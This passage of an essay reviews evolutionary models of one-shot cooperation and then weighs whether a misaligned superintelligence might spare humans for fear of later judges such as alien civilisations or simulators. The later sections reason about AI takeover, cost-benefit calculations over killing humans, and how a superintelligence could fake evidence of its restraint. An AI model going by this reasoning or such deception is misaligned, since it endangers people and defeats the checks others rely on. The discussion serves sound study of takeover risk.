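In the second set, agents always acted on their beliefs, but evolution determined how much evidence they needed to believe that an encounter was one-shot. With similar settings, they evolved to cooperate in about 60% of one-shot encounters and to defect in only 1% of repeated ones. One-shot cooperation failed to evolve mainly where relationships were so short, or benefits so small, that cooperation wasn't advantageous even in repeated encounters.

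Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, objects that the agents had only two strategies. An agent who defected first could never make amends, so a first defection always ended the relationship. Zefferman reran the simulations with a repentant strategy, which defects once and then cooperates, and one-shot cooperation became less common. It almost disappeared when he added a forgiving strategy, which overlooks a single defection, and a more cautious repentant strategy, which goes back to defecting if its partner does not cooperate.

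Zefferman also examined agents with no cue at all, the case that should most favour one-shot cooperation. Such cooperation was stable in 237 of 250 combinations of settings with the original strategies, in 160 with the simple repentant strategy, and in none with the last mixture. He concludes that repeated dealings can lead groups to very different customs. On his account, people evolved to learn the customs of their own group, and many groups happen to have cooperative ones.

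Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains*, reply that these results fit their model. In Zefferman's last mixture, defecting first is the best choice even in a relationship that is certain to be long, so a player loses nothing by mistaking it for a single encounter. This is a fair defence of the model's logic, but it also means the model explains human generosity only if our ancestors' partners were unforgiving enough that defecting first led to large losses, as the simulations assume.

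Later work adds to the doubts. In *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) question how robust the result is. *Super-additive cooperation* finds that when people can choose how much to cooperate, neither repeated dealings nor competition between groups on its own reliably supports cooperation.

### Sparing humans for the sake of later judges

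Delton and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to being watched. Someone who wrongly believes that nobody can see her may lose far more by defecting than she gains. A similar argument is that even a superintelligence with no concern for humans might spare them, because it could not be sure that nobody would ever judge how it had treated its creators.

The judges might be other civilisations. The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues have proposed that fast-expanding civilisations are rare and young, so the light from their expansion has not yet reached us. If so, a superintelligence from Earth might eventually meet one. A civilisation that learned the superintelligence had killed its makers might treat it as a threat or refuse to trade with it. The judges might also be more advanced beings running our world as a simulation to test how the superintelligence behaves. The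 argument works even if neither kind of judge exists, provided the superintelligence thinks they might.

Suppose an agent loses 0.001 units of utility by sparing humans, but would lose 1,000 if it killed them and a judge found out and disapproved. Sparing them is then the better bet if the chance of such a judge is above one in a million. It is not dominant, because killing them is better by 0.001 if there is no such judge.

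Some judges might also reward ruthlessness. A simulator might be selecting for systems that remove every obstacle, or a warlike civilisation might respect only such systems. If such a judge would give the superintelligence 1,000 for killing humans, the chance of a disapproving judge must exceed the chance of an approving one by more than one in a million for sparing humans to be the better choice. Nobody has evidence about either probability. The argument's proponent replies that irreversible destruction would be imprudent while the superintelligence remains unsure. This option-value argument for waiting protects humans only until the superintelligence learns more or decides that it never will.

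The effect of reputation also depends on how the superintelligence makes decisions. If it follows causal decision theory, reputation gives it a reason to be merciful only if a judge could find out what it did. If it follows evidential decision theory, it may treat its own mercy as evidence that other superintelligences are merciful, or its own ruthlessness as evidence that it is the kind that survives.

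#### What survival would signal

Sparing humans requires so little sacrifice that it is an attractive precaution but a weak signal. Suppose a reputation for restraint is worth 10 to any superintelligence. If sparing humans means losing only 0.001, both peaceful and ruthless superintelligences will do it, so a stranger who finds living humans learns almost nothing about which kind spared them. Restraint would distinguish the peaceful ones only if a ruthless one lost more than 10 by it and a peaceful one lost less. Giving humans freedom and a large share of resources might meet this condition, but the argument could then no longer rely on the sacrifice being small.

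Observers could still learn something from a superintelligence killing humans. If even ruthless superintelligences spare their creators for show, one that kills them stands out as exceptionally dangerous or short-sighted. Killing humans might therefore badly damage its reputation, even if sparing them would improve it only slightly. But this depends on strangers expecting restraint, just as a donor's reputation matters only if other people act on it.

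Strangers may also have better evidence than how a superintelligence treated its creators. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares have suggested that advanced AIs could inspect each other's minds or build a third AI that both trust. If they can do this safely, how each treated its creators matters less. The proponent of sparing replies that a superintelligence would expose its weaknesses by opening its mind, and that a more advanced stranger could fake what it revealed about its own. The superintelligence could show that its creators were alive without exposing those weaknesses.

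That evidence might also be easy to fake. A superintelligence could kill humans and fabricate records of their happy lives, or keep a few under such tight control that they always appeared content. If strangers knew the evidence was easy to fake, they would stop asking for it, and the superintelligence would have no reputation to protect. The proponent admits to having no strong answer, and suggests only that a superintelligence that really had spared its creators would want to make this easy to check.

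The judges might not care about humans at all. Governments sometimes object to how other countries treat animals, as Australia has objected to Japanese whaling, but such complaints rarely determine relations between them. If humans could build a rival superintelligence or side with a hostile civilisation, sparing them would also risk much more than the resources needed to keep them alive.

The proponent claims only that a misaligned superintelligence could have a reason of this kind, not that it probably would or that anyone should rely on it. At best, the argument supports a temporary reprieve, and it establishes little about how humans would live. A superintelligence that wanted only to show that its creators were alive could keep them powerless and at bare subsistence, which would be worse than extinction on some moral views.
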